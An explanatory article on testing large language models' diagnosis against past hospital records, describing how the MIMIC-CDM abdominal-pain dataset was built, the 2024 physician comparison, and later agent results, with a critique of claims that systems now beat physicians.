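# Evaluating language-model diagnosis on past hospital records: what higher accuracy than physicians shows

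## Testing diagnosis on past hospital records

Retrospective evaluation tests a diagnostic system on patients whose care is over and whose outcome is recorded. Researchers remove the diagnosis from a patient's hospital file, give the rest to the system, and compare its answer with the removed diagnosis. Many now use this method on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests.

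In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients and then observe what happens to them. This takes months or years and can expose sick people to an untried tool. A retrospective test avoids both problems because the records already exist and the model's answers can't affect the patients' care. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, ran such a test on records of emergency patients with abdominal pain from one Boston hospital, and the models scored well below physicians. By 2026, other groups were reporting systems that scored above physicians on records of this kind.

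### What a health record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file on a patient. It holds notes, test results, imaging reports, orders and diagnosis codes. Many people write in it, at different times and for different readers.

In the United States, federal rules set some of the contents and deadlines for hospital records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the country's largest public health insurance programmes, sets these rules for participating hospitals. In its rule on medical records, CMS (2020) requires every entry to carry a date, a time and the authentication of the person responsible. The record must include a history and physical examination within 24 hours of admission, and CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) keeps this deadline. Hospitals have until 30 days after discharge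 to record the final diagnosis.

| Part of the record | Who usually produces it | When |
|---|---|---|
| History and physical examination | The admitting clinician | Within 24 hours of admission, and before any surgery |
| Admitting diagnosis | The admitting clinician | At admission |
| Orders for tests, drugs and procedures | The practitioner who gives the order | Throughout the stay |
| Vital signs and nursing notes | Nurses | Throughout the stay |
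| Laboratory results | The laboratory | As each result comes back |
| Imaging reports | A radiologist | After each scan |
| Discharge summary | A physician, often one in training | On or near the day of discharge |
| Diagnosis codes | Professional coders, who read the signed notes | After the stay |

The early entries come from people who do not yet know what is wrong with the patient, and the late ones from people who know or believe they know. A single document can contain both kinds of text. A radiology report, for example, has a "findings" section for what the radiologist sees on the scan and an "impression" section for what they conclude from it.

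The discharge summary is the clearest example of a text written after the diagnosis is known. It covers why the patient came in, what happened in hospital and what should happen next. *A Quality Improvement Approach to Improving Discharge Documentation* (Banker, Lakhaney and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff write it at a children's teaching hospital in New York. Residents (physicians in training) fill in a template throughout the stay. One of them signs it, typically on the day of discharge, and the senior physician in charge can correct it before co-signing. In a sample of 320 summaries, residents had finished all but one by the day the patient left, and summaries had an average of 2.2 resident authors.

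Suppose a man comes to the emergency department on Monday evening with pain around the navel. The physician records his account and the examination results while appendicitis, a kidney stone and a stomach infection are all still possible. On Tuesday surgeons remove an inflamed appendix. On Wednesday a resident writes the discharge summary, which includes a history of the present illness, and describes Monday's symptoms again. The resident now knows that the pain's move to the lower right side was a sign of appendicitis and that the man's remark about a bad oyster was irrelevant. The discharge summary is a case summary, an edited account of an illness that someone wrote or selected after the diagnosis was known.

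Discharge summaries can differ from the rest of the patient's file. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* compared 90 summaries from three Canadian teaching hospitals with the patients' charts. Only one lacked a discharge diagnosis, but about one in three had errors in the items on medication. Residents in their first two months wrote these summaries, so more experienced physicians may make fewer errors.

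### MIMIC-IV

Hospitals seldom let outsiders read patient files, for privacy reasons. A well-known exception is MIMIC-IV, the fourth in a series of databases called the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built from its records with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Despite its name, the database includes many patients who were never in intensive care. Version 3.1, released in October 2024 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*), covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 223,452 had at least one hospital stay, with 546,028 stays in total. The other 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department.

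The team de-identified the database by removing whatever could reveal who a patient was. They replaced the identifiers of patients and stays with random numbers, and moved all dates into an invented period between 2100 and 2200, using a different offset for each patient. Two blood tests taken from the same patient four hours apart are therefore still four hours apart, but dates cannot be compared between patients, and a researcher can learn the true time of a patient's care only to within a three-year band. The team deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain, as they do in a working hospital's files.

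The free text is in a companion collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. Three underscores replace each name or other identifying detail that the software found. These notes matter more for testing diagnosis than the tables of numbers do, because the patient's story and the physicians' conclusions are mostly in prose.

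Researchers anywhere can apply for access. They take a training course on research with human data and sign a data use agreement that bars them from sharing the files or trying to identify anyone. The agreement also affects which models researchers test. In 2024, it kept Hager and colleagues from sending records to models that run only on a company's servers, so they used models they could download.

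Other teams have built smaller diagnostic datasets from MIMIC-IV. The 2024 result is based on MIMIC-CDM, which Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024) drew from an earlier version of the database in *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*. It contains 2,400 patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases. Another dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Ext Cardiac Disease*, contains 4,761 patients with heart disease.

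### Why researchers left exam questions behind

The first medical tests of language models mostly used questions from licensing exams. Each question describes an invented patient in a short paragraph, called a vignette, and lists possible answers, one of which is correct. Models soon did very well, and by the time Hager and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 90.2% on MedQA, a set of 12,723 questions from the US licensing exam.

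They objected that an exam of this sort measures medical knowledge and leaves out most of what a physician does with it. An exam question supplies every fact needed for the answer, whereas a physician in an emergency department starts with a complaint and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order, and when the evidence is good enough to stop. Hager and colleagues found only one earlier study that had followed a language model through that whole process, and it used 36 invented patients and prepared lists of possible answers. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, an essay from the same project, adds that test questions are built to have one correct answer that follows from the facts given, which is not guaranteed with real patients.

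*AIPatient Arena (2026)*, which turned the health records of 437 patients into simulated consultations, found that most medical evaluations were still static, limited to a single exchange or focused narrowly on outcomes.

### How a test on past records works

Every such test needs a reference diagnosis, which the researchers treat as correct when they score the answers. It is usually the diagnosis that the hospital recorded at discharge. Choosing an appropriate reference standard was a problem long before language models. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare (2026)* lists it among the familiar questions that recur in evaluating these models, along with whether a study has enough cases to detect a difference.

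Diagnostic accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer matches the reference diagnosis:

accuracy = number of matching answers ÷ number of cases

A diagnosis need not match the recorded one word for word to count as correct. In MIMIC-CDM, for example, "ruptured appendix" counts as appendicitis. There is also more than one way to average accuracy. If a model correctly diagnoses 63 of 70 patients with appendicitis and 15 of 30 with pancreatitis, its accuracy over all 100 patients is 78%, but the mean of its accuracies for the two diseases (90% and 50%) is 70%. Hager and colleagues used the second method, which keeps high accuracy on a common disease from hiding failures on a rarer one.

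Researchers must also decide how much information to give the model, and when. In the full-information setting, they give it the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports all at once. Hager and colleagues compare this to a second reader, who gives an independent opinion after the physician in charge has gathered the evidence and reached a diagnosis.

In the sequential setting, the model starts with the patient's history and gets other findings only on request. In one example, a patient has had four days of pain in the upper abdomen that began after a heavy dinner. The model first requests the physical examination, which shows that the upper abdomen is tender. It then requests a blood count and a test for amylase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed. The amylase is high, and the model answers "pancreatitis". A program looks up each request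 in the patient's file. It can return only tests that the hospital did at the time, because no new tests can be ordered for a past case. If the file doesn't contain a requested test, the program reports this and prompts the model for another step.

A model's score of, say, 80% means little without a comparison. The physician baseline is the score of physicians tested for this purpose, under conditions the researchers set. It normally comes from a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose recorded cases of patients they never met. Hager and colleagues recruited four hospital physicians and gave them each case as a PDF, with the same information in the same order as the models received. A baseline obtained from the same files in this way does not measure the accuracy of the physicians who treated the patients, whose own conclusions normally supply the reference diagnosis.

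### From a higher score to better care

In 2024, Hager and colleagues found that models scored below physicians and concluded that, without extensive supervision, the models would lower the quality of care. Some systems now score above physicians on past cases. The same reasoning from test scores to patient care leads to a far more welcome conclusion, that these systems would diagnose patients better than physicians do and that patients would benefit from their use.

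The starting point is a measurement on files, and the conclusion is about people who have yet to fall ill. Five premises connect them.

1. The reference diagnosis is right, and the scoring is fair. A model earns its points by agreeing with the record, so the record has to name the disease that the patient really had. Equivalent answers in different words must also count equally, whether a model or a physician gave them.

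2. The cases resemble the patients whom the model would serve. The resemblance has to hold for the diseases they have, how severe and how common these are, and the hospitals and countries in which they seek care. It also has to hold for the people a dataset leaves out, such as those with an unclear diagnosis or no serious illness at all.

3. The input resembles what is known at the time of care. A clinician decides with the facts available at that hour, some of them missing and some of them wrong. The premise is that the text given to the model holds about the same facts, in about the same state, even where it comes from a document that someone wrote later; in MIMIC-CDM, both the history and the physical examination come from the discharge summary.

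4. The physicians' score represents physicians at work. Those in a reader study work from a file, under the study's rules on time, reference books and the form of the answer. Their score has to be close to what physicians of the relevant kind achieve with patients in front of them and their usual tools and colleagues at hand.

5. Higher accuracy leads to better care. A correct diagnosis helps a patient through the decisions that follow from it, such as an operation, a drug or a safe discharge home. The premise is that a model's additional correct answers would reach the people who make those decisions, change what they do, and leave patients in better health.

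## How MIMIC-CDM was built and what the first models scored

Hager and colleagues published the 2,400 cases of MIMIC-CDM, and the first scores on them, in July 2024. Those scores are now out of date, because the models tested were from 2023 and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The dataset is still in use. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) tested a new method on the same cases.

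### Choosing the patients

The team wanted several diseases that begin with the same complaint. As *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* explains, a model that works only for appendicitis is of little use, because a physician would first have to suspect appendicitis before turning to it. They settled on abdominal pain, which accounts for about 10% of visits to emergency departments, and on four diseases that cause it:

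- appendicitis, an inflammation of the appendix (957 patients)
- cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder (648 patients)
- pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas (538 patients)
- diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the wall of the colon (257 patients)

Standard tests can tell these four apart, and the Boston files contain the results of those tests.

The team first searched MIMIC-IV's table of diagnosis codes for the four diseases. A code does not show why a patient came to the hospital. Someone admitted after a heart attack may develop an inflamed gallbladder two weeks later and receive the same code as someone who arrived with one. The team therefore checked the discharge diagnosis in each patient's discharge summary by hand and kept only patients whose diagnosis listed one of the four diseases first. They also dropped anyone who had more than one of the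 four.

The team then removed patients whose history already named the disease. Most of them had come from another hospital that had made the diagnosis, so the Boston file lacked the results of the first tests. The team also removed patients whose records lacked a physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging, because a model must be able to request each of these during the test. They set no target for the size of the dataset and included all 2,400 patients in the database who met the rules. These rules produce complete files but make the patients less varied than those in an emergency department.

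Patients with appendicitis had a median age of 36, compared with 59 or 60 for the other three diseases. Hager and colleagues state that the models had no access to age, sex or race, because MIMIC-IV's de-identification had removed them. This may not hold for sex. In the sample case they published, the history uses the word "her" and the scan report mentions a uterus.

### Assembling each case

The team took the history and the physical examination from the discharge summary, and the rest from the hospital's tables and radiology reports.

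The team included every laboratory test from the stay and from the day before admission. The earlier tests matter because emergency staff often draw blood before the hospital formally admits the patient, and MIMIC-IV contains millions of tests that are not linked to any stay. The team excluded earlier tests that belonged to a different admission. When the hospital repeated a test, they kept only the first result, so that the values would reflect the patient's condition before treatment.

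A model may request the same test under several names, such as "CBC", "complete blood count" or the names of the separate measurements within it. The team compiled a dictionary that links synonyms, abbreviations and common groups of tests to the entries in the database. They expanded it during trial runs until the program answering the models' requests recognised every test the models named.

The team labeled each imaging report with the part of the body and the type of scan. They assigned both labels by searching the examination's name for keywords, which they corrected by hand until every report had the right labels. They grouped some rare scans with more common ones. For example, a CT scan of the urinary tract counts as CT, and a model that requests an MRI can receive an MRCP, a magnetic resonance scan of the bile and pancreatic ducts. They kept only the "findings" section of each report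 because the radiologist's conclusions often name the disease, which would have made the task trivial. The findings alone sometimes make it nearly trivial.

To judge the treatments that models recommended, the team also needed to know what the hospital had done. The table of procedure codes often lacked even major operations, so they combined it with the list of procedures in the discharge summary. Finally, they replaced any remaining mention of the patient's main diagnosis in the text with the three underscores that MIMIC-IV uses in place of names.

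The finished dataset contains 138,788 laboratory results from 480 different tests, 4,403 results from tests for microbes, and 5,959 imaging reports. That is about 60 test results and two or three imaging reports per patient. Most of the imaging reports are from abdominal CT scans (1,836), chest X-rays (1,728) and abdominal ultrasounds (1,325).

### One case in the sequential setting

Hager and colleagues published a full example of the sequential setting, using WizardLM, one of the models they tested, and invented patient data to protect privacy. The program's opening instructions allow the model two kinds of reply. To get more information, it writes its reasoning, names one of three actions (physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging) and gives the details of the request. To finish, it writes its reasoning, a final diagnosis and a treatment.

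The program then supplies the history. A woman has had pain in the lower right abdomen for three days. It grew much worse overnight and woke her from sleep, and she has nausea and chills but has not vomited. The case continues as follows:

1. WizardLM requests the physical examination. The program returns the whole recorded examination, which describes a soft abdomen that is tender at the lower right. The patient's temperature is normal, her heart rate is 44 and her blood pressure is 104/69.
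2. WizardLM requests a blood count, liver and kidney tests, and a urine test. The count of white blood cells is high, at 16,800 per microlitre, which suggests inflammation.
3. WizardLM requests an ultrasound of the lower right abdomen. The file contains none, so the program replies that ultrasound is not available and suggests another type of imaging.
4. WizardLM requests a CT scan of the abdomen. The report describes a widened structure, up to 10 millimetres across and probably the appendix, with signs of inflammation around it.
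5. WizardLM requests "surgery", which is not one of the three actions. The program lists the permitted actions again.
6. WizardLM gives the diagnosis as acute appendicitis and the treatment as removal of the appendix.

This answer counts as correct because the program compares only the first diagnosis in the final answer with the recorded one. Earlier errors do not affect diagnostic accuracy. In step 2, for example, WizardLM's reasoning described a blood pressure of 104/69 as slightly elevated, although it is normal, and the other vital signs as normal, although a heart rate of 44 is slow.

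If a laboratory test is missing from the file, as the ultrasound was in step 3, the program returns "NA" instead of a value. If the hospital did the same kind of scan several times, the program returns the earliest report first, then the next one if the model requests the scan again.

Hager and colleagues defend this treatment of missing tests in two ways. First, MIMIC-IV contains everything the hospital gathered during the stay, so the file should hold enough for a diagnosis. Second, hospitals sometimes lack a scanner or a test, and a useful model should be able to manage without it. The first argument is sound for a model that requests roughly the same tests as the Boston physicians did. A model that requests a different but equally good test may find no result in the file, and then has to reach the diagnosis using the tests the physicians ordered.

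All the models could handle at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 2,400 words, including the instructions and their own replies. When a case came close to this limit, the program had the model summarise each finding and replaced the full text with the summaries. If that did not free enough space, the program forced the model to give a diagnosis. Without the summaries, mean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

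### The full-information version

The team made a second version of the dataset, MIMIC-CDM-FI, for the full-information setting. The findings always come in the same order (history, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging), and the model replies with only a diagnosis.

"Full information" covers only part of a patient's file. The team included the laboratory tests that medical guidelines recommend for confirming or ruling out any of the four diseases, and all abdominal imaging. They left out imaging of other parts of the body, such as chest X-rays, to save space. Cases average 2,080 tokens, but the longest has 15,023, so the models had to work from summaries of the longest cases.

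### The models

All five models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Each had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Three were general-purpose models with additional training in following instructions: Meta's own Llama 2 Chat, Microsoft's WizardLM, and OASST (Open Assistant). The other two, Clinical Camel and Meditron, had additional training on medical text. In the sequential setting, these two could not follow the instructions and produced repetitive nonsense, so the team tested them only with full information.

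The choice of models followed from the data use agreement. PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC-IV, had said in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) that users may not send records to OpenAI's servers or enter them into ChatGPT. It also suggested some cloud services, including a Microsoft service that offers OpenAI's models, provided users opt out of human review of their data. Hager and colleagues read the agreement more strictly and avoided these services too. Google refused their repeated requests for access to its medical model Med-PaLM. In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet still strongly recommends running models locally. It accepts a cloud service only if the service does not keep the data, train on it or let employees read it.

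Another reason Hager and colleagues avoided commercial models was that the models might have been trained on the test cases. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on its users' conversations, and some users may have pasted in MIMIC records in breach of the agreement. Meta said it had trained Llama 2 only on publicly available data, which made exposure to the test cases much less likely.

The study tested the best models that could be downloaded, but GPT-4, a much stronger model, was already on the market. The scores therefore don't show what the best models of the time could do. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, Llama 2 scored 58.4%, slightly above the 53.6% of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and far below GPT-4's 90.2%.

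### The reader study

For the physician baseline, the team drew 80 cases at random from MIMIC-CDM-FI, 20 for each disease. They added 20 patients with other conditions (gastritis, urinary tract infection, acid reflux and hernia) so that the physicians would not notice that the scored cases covered only four diagnoses. The added cases did not count towards the score.

Four hospitalists, physicians who specialise in treating hospital patients, diagnosed all 100 cases in random order. Three were residents at two university hospitals in Munich, with two to four years of experience. The fourth worked at a hospital in Delaware and had 29 years of experience. All had worked in emergency departments. The German physicians did not know the American medical abbreviations, so the team wrote them out.

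The German residents averaged 87.5% (70 of the 80 cases), and the American physician scored 92.5% (74 cases). Hager and colleagues suggest that experience, language and differences between the two countries' guidelines could explain the gap. Because the study included only one American physician, it cannot separate these causes.

The four physicians averaged 89%, and the five models scored 16 to 25 points lower. Most models matched the physicians on appendicitis, which three of the four physicians diagnosed correctly in all 20 patients. Most of the gap came from cholecystitis and diverticulitis. Meditron, for instance, diagnosed "gallstones" in most patients who had cholecystitis and did not mention inflammation, so its answers counted as wrong. Medical training brought no clear advantage overall. Clinical Camel did better than Llama 2 Chat, but neither it nor Meditron, the other medical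 model, was significantly better than OASST or WizardLM.

The gap between physicians and each model was statistically significant. The team ran each model 20 times on the 80 cases, which averages out random variation in its answers but doesn't add patients. Each disease has only 20 patients, so one case moves a physician's score for that disease by five points. A gap of 16 points or more is too wide for a few unusual cases to explain, but a sample this small could not reliably detect a difference of two or three points.

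### Scores in the two settings

The team then ran the three general-purpose models on all 2,400 patients in both settings. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with full information, followed by accuracy in the sequential setting.

| Disease | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 95.1% → 74.6% | 96.9% → 82.0% | 96.5% → 78.4% |
| Cholecystitis | 48.1% → 33.8% | 61.4% → 48.0% | 37.4% → 47.4% |
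| Diverticulitis | 44.0% → 34.2% | 48.2% → 45.5% | 52.9% → 44.4% |
| Pancreatitis | 48.0% → 39.2% | 64.5% → 44.1% | 73.8% → 45.5% |
| Mean of the four | 58.8% → 45.5% | 67.8% → 54.9% | 65.1% → 53.9% |

Mean accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when the models had to gather the information themselves. These means give each disease equal weight. They would be higher if each patient counted equally, at about 75% for OASST with full information, for example, because appendicitis was both the most common disease and the easiest for the models to diagnose. Hager and colleagues think it was easy because most of the radiology reports describe an enlarged or fluid-filled appendix and mention little else that could mislead the models.

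The one exception to the trend was WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis, which rose by 10 points in the sequential setting, where the model received less of the file. This may be because these models often did better with less information, as the team found in later tests described below.

No physician took the sequential test. The physicians' score of 89% comes from 80 cases in the full-information setting, so it is not a baseline for the models' sequential scores. Physicians might also have scored lower if they had needed to request each finding from the same program. The study shows how much accuracy these models lost by gathering information themselves, but not whether physicians would have lost less.

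### Tests, laboratory values and treatment

Hager and colleagues also compared the models' requests with medical guidelines. The guidelines for all four diseases include a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98.1% of patients, OASST for 87.7% and WizardLM for 63.9%.

The team grouped the laboratory tests that the guidelines require and counted a group as covered if the model requested at least one test from it. All four diseases need a test for inflammation. Cholecystitis also needs tests of the liver and gallbladder, and pancreatitis needs a test of pancreatic enzymes and a test of the disease's severity. The hospital's physicians had covered every required group for every patient, but none of the models did so consistently. OASST requested a test for inflammation for 93.3% of patients with appendicitis, but it requested pancreatic enzymes for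 only 56.5% of patients with pancreatitis. The missing enzyme tests probably account for part of its 20-point fall on that disease, since a raised enzyme level is one of the main signs of pancreatitis.

The models also often gave a diagnosis without requesting any abdominal imaging. Every patient in the dataset had such imaging, partly because the team had excluded patients without it.

In a separate test, the team checked whether the models could interpret laboratory results. They gave the models one result at a time, with the normal range for that test, and asked whether the result was low, normal or high. Someone with no medical training could do this by comparing the numbers.

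| Type of result | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low results classified correctly | 26.5% | 70.2% | 45.8% |
| High results classified correctly | 50.1% | 77.2% | 24.1% |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so Llama 2 Chat did worse than chance on low results, as did WizardLM on high ones. When the team removed all normal results from the full-information cases, diagnostic accuracy generally improved, especially for cholecystitis.

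The models' treatment recommendations were uneven. The team scored them only for patients the model had diagnosed correctly, and scored operations only if the hospital had performed them. All three models recommended removing the appendix for about 97% of such patients with appendicitis. They mentioned antibiotics for far fewer appendicitis patients (8.5% for Llama 2 Chat, 26.0% for OASST and 6.0% for WizardLM), although antibiotics are essential under the guidelines. The team had instructed the models to keep the treatment "direct and to the point", which may partly explain the omission. A model that answered only "appendectomy" lost the marks for antibiotics, fluids and pain relief.

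Brevity is a less convincing explanation for the failures on severe disease, where answers left out the main treatment for patients in danger. Of the 39 patients with diverticulitis who had part of the colon removed, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed nine correctly and recommended the operation for two of them. OASST diagnosed 12 correctly and recommended it for none. No model recommended drainage for any of the patients with pancreatitis who had needed it. These counts are very small.

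### Wording, order and quantity of information

The models often changed their diagnosis when asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", a rewording that would not change a physician's answer. Hager and colleagues tried several versions of the instructions on the full-information cases. Asking for the "main diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered WizardLM's on cholecystitis by 10.6 points. Asking for the "primary diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points, while removing the instructions altogether lowered it by 16.0 points.

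The order of the findings also affected accuracy. The team kept the history first and tried all six possible orders of the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. Accuracy on appendicitis changed by less than one point, but Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18 points. Hager and colleagues' detailed results show that it recognised 66% of patients with pancreatitis when the laboratory results came last, after the imaging and physical examination, and 48% in the usual order, which ends with the imaging. An order that improved accuracy on one disease often reduced it on another. For OASST, the mean over the four diseases varied by less than three points, so reporting only the mean would have hidden much of the problem.

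The team also tested the models on shortened cases that contained the history and only one other kind of finding. Surprisingly, for almost every disease, at least one shortened version gave better results than the full case. With only the history and imaging reports, accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points for Llama 2 Chat and 16.5 for WizardLM. With only the history and laboratory results, accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.5 for OASST and 8.6 for WizardLM.

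If someone had picked the kind of finding that worked best for each disease, Llama 2 Chat's mean accuracy would have risen by 13.4 points, to about 72%. Nobody could do this in a hospital without already suspecting the right disease. Hager and colleagues object to choosing the best order or wording for the same reason. A physician would have to guess the diagnosis first, and the model would then be more likely to agree with the guess, which defeats the purpose of a second opinion.

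The models also often formatted their replies incorrectly. In the sequential setting, they worded a request wrongly about once every two to four patients, and about once every two to five patients they requested something that did not exist, such as "consult specialist". These errors had little direct effect on the accuracy figures because the program supplied the information whenever it could interpret the request. With hospital software that requires a fixed format, someone would have had to check the output.

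### Limits that the team named

Hager and colleagues list several limits of their study. The comparison with physicians was small, with four physicians and 80 cases, and the team wanted more of both, including physicians from more varied backgrounds. The records are in English and come from one American hospital, and the scoring used American guidelines. Llama 2 was well suited to these records because over 98% of its training text was in English. The team did not know whether the results would hold in other languages or in countries with different guidelines.

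They also acknowledged that the four diseases are only a few of the many possible causes of abdominal pain, so they reported accuracy separately for each disease and warned against relying on measures that count false alarms. A dataset in which every patient has one of four diseases cannot show how often a model would diagnose appendicitis in someone whose illness is not among the four.

On the dataset's page, Hager and colleagues add that keeping only the first result of each laboratory test hides how the disease developed and how the patient responded to treatment. But the models were poor at reasoning about time, so several results for the same test might have seemed to contradict each other.

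The study also tested models working alone, because this is cheaper and easier to repeat than a test that needs physicians every time. But the team saw more promise in physicians and models working together. They suggested using the same dataset to study this collaboration, including whether physicians would trust a model's answer too readily.

The team wrote that future models might soon match or outperform physicians in residency, and they set up a public leaderboard for new results on the dataset. By November 2026, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) had reported 87.9% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in a sequential test on a newer set of 10,000 MIMIC-IV cases. This result is not directly comparable with the 2024 test because the newer set covers 19 groups of diagnoses.

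## Accuracy gains over physicians reported since 2024

In 2024, four physicians averaged 89% on 80 cases from MIMIC-CDM, and every model scored well below them. Researchers have since narrowed that gap on the same dataset with newer models and with agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls tools. One group has reported a score slightly above the physicians'. MIRA, an agent tested on other MIMIC-IV patients, had a much wider lead over new groups of physicians who worked through the same cases.

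### Newer models and the "Optimization Paradox"

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested eight models in the sequential setting. They used 20 cases to write the models' instructions and split the other 2,380 into two halves of 1,190, training no model on either. On the first half, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 78.0%, followed by GPT-4o at 76.5%, and o3-mini scored lowest, at 61.6%. These figures count every patient equally. By that measure, OASST, the best model in the sequential test of 2024, would have scored about 60%.

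The team mainly wanted to know whether combining the best components produces the best system. They divided diagnosis into three tasks: requesting information, classifying laboratory values as low, normal or high, and naming the disease. For each task, they chose the model that had done best on the first half of the cases. GPT-4o requested the information, GPT-4.1 classified the laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

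On the second half, this "Best of Breed" system correctly classified 85.5% of laboratory values but correctly diagnosed only 67.7% of patients. A multi-agent system assembled without this selection correctly diagnosed 77.4%, or about 115 more patients. The Best of Breed system beat only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems and one of the eight single models on diagnosis.

Bedi and colleagues attribute the loss to the way information passed between the agents. Their figures support this, since each of the three models had diagnosed between 74% and 78% of patients when it did all three tasks itself. The team's method of choosing the components may also have contributed. To pick the model for requesting information, they divided each model's coverage of the guidelines' recommended tests by the number of tests it ordered, which favors models that order fewer tests. Across all 34 systems, this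 ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06).

The 2024 models were noticeably weak at reading laboratory values, but newer models have largely overcome this. The Best of Breed result shows that a system can read these values well and still make the wrong diagnosis, so the whole system needs to be tested.

### Open models run inside the hospital

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested an agent that a hospital can run on its own computers, so patient records stay in the building. They ran it on all 2,400 cases of MIMIC-CDM and describe no training on them. Averaged over five runs with each base model, the agent scored 83.8% with Qwen-3.5 and 81.2% with GLM-4.5-Air. The best earlier result for a downloadable model on the dataset's public leaderboard was 70.5%, for Gemma-3.

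The team kept the 2024 scoring program, which checks each answer against a list of accepted terms, so that their scores would be comparable with the leaderboard. But they changed the start of each case. In 2024 the model received the patient's written history at once, whereas this agent had to obtain it by questioning a patient simulator, a language model that plays the patient. The 13-point rise therefore reflects both a new agent design and newer models, and the study can't separate their effects.

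Zhang and colleagues did not ask physicians to work through the MIMIC-CDM cases, and neither did Bedi and colleagues.

### An agent that learns from solved cases

*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, the system that scored above the physicians. DxEvolve works in the sequential setting, and its instructions require at least one physical examination, one laboratory test and one scan before it gives a diagnosis. This requirement rules out a common failure of the 2024 models. DxEvolve can also search medical guidelines and PubMed, a database of medical papers. The team tested it with four downloadable base models: Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7.

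DxEvolve also keeps notes on past cases. After each practice case, the base model receives the correct diagnosis, a flag showing whether its own answer was right, and the tests that the treating clinicians ordered. It then writes a short note, which the agent retrieves when a similar patient appears. One note came from the case of a woman with previous abdominal surgery who had pain on the right side of the abdomen, vomiting and chills. The agent had diagnosed a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue, but the reference diagnosis was cholecystitis. The note describes this kind of patient, lists the right answer and the mistake, recommends an ultrasound first, and warns against letting the earlier surgery decide the diagnosis.

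The notes carry information from the dataset's answers into the test, which has much the same effect as training the models, even though the team did not change their parameters. For their main test, Ren and colleagues drew 400 cases at random and built the notes from the other 2,000. Averaged over the base models, accuracy was 11.2% higher than with the 2024 procedure and 9.1% higher than with DxEvolve without its notes, so most of the improvement came from the notes. Almost all of the notes' benefit came from the first 1,000 practice cases.

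The team also tested DxEvolve on 293 patients from a hospital in China, using notes from MIMIC-CDM. For the three diseases that both datasets contain, the full system gained 10.2% over the 2024 procedure, about half of it from the notes. For two diseases that the notes did not cover, the gain was 17.1%, about a quarter of it from the notes. The notes were therefore of some use elsewhere, but they helped most with patients from the same Boston hospital and with the same four diseases.

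### Reusing the physicians' score from 2024

To compare DxEvolve with physicians, Ren and colleagues ran it on the 80 cases from the 2024 reader study and built its notes from the remaining cases. It scored 90.4% with what they call state-of-the-art base models. They used the physicians' average from the 2024 study, 88.8% before rounding, as the baseline and recruited no physicians for this test.

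The difference of 1.6 percentage points is about one patient in 80. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 90.4% extends more than six points in either direction. The data support Ren and colleagues' summary, which calls the result "comparable" to the physicians', but not their claim elsewhere that it surpasses them.

Reusing an old score also assumes that both sides had comparable conditions. The physicians worked in the full-information setting, while DxEvolve had to request each finding. Ren and colleagues regard this as a handicap for their system and call the physicians' score an anchor, not a head-to-head comparison. Other differences favoured DxEvolve. It had notes from more than 2,000 solved cases from the same hospital, all involving one of the four diseases in the test. The physicians had no such notes, and the 20 unscored cases in their study hid how few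 diagnoses were being tested.

A new reader study could have given physicians the same sequential task, and the same practice cases if the aim was to compare how well physicians and DxEvolve learn. Without such a study, it is unknown how physicians would have scored under DxEvolve's conditions.

### Which scores can be compared

The table lists the main results on MIMIC-CDM, with the physicians' score for reference.

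| Study | Base model | Setting | Use of other cases in the dataset | Test cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, single model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sequential | 20 cases to write instructions | 1,190 | 78.0% |
| Bedi and colleagues, Best of Breed | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sequential | 1,190 cases to choose the components | 1,190 | 67.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-3.5 | Sequential, with a patient simulator | None described | 2,400 | 83.8% |
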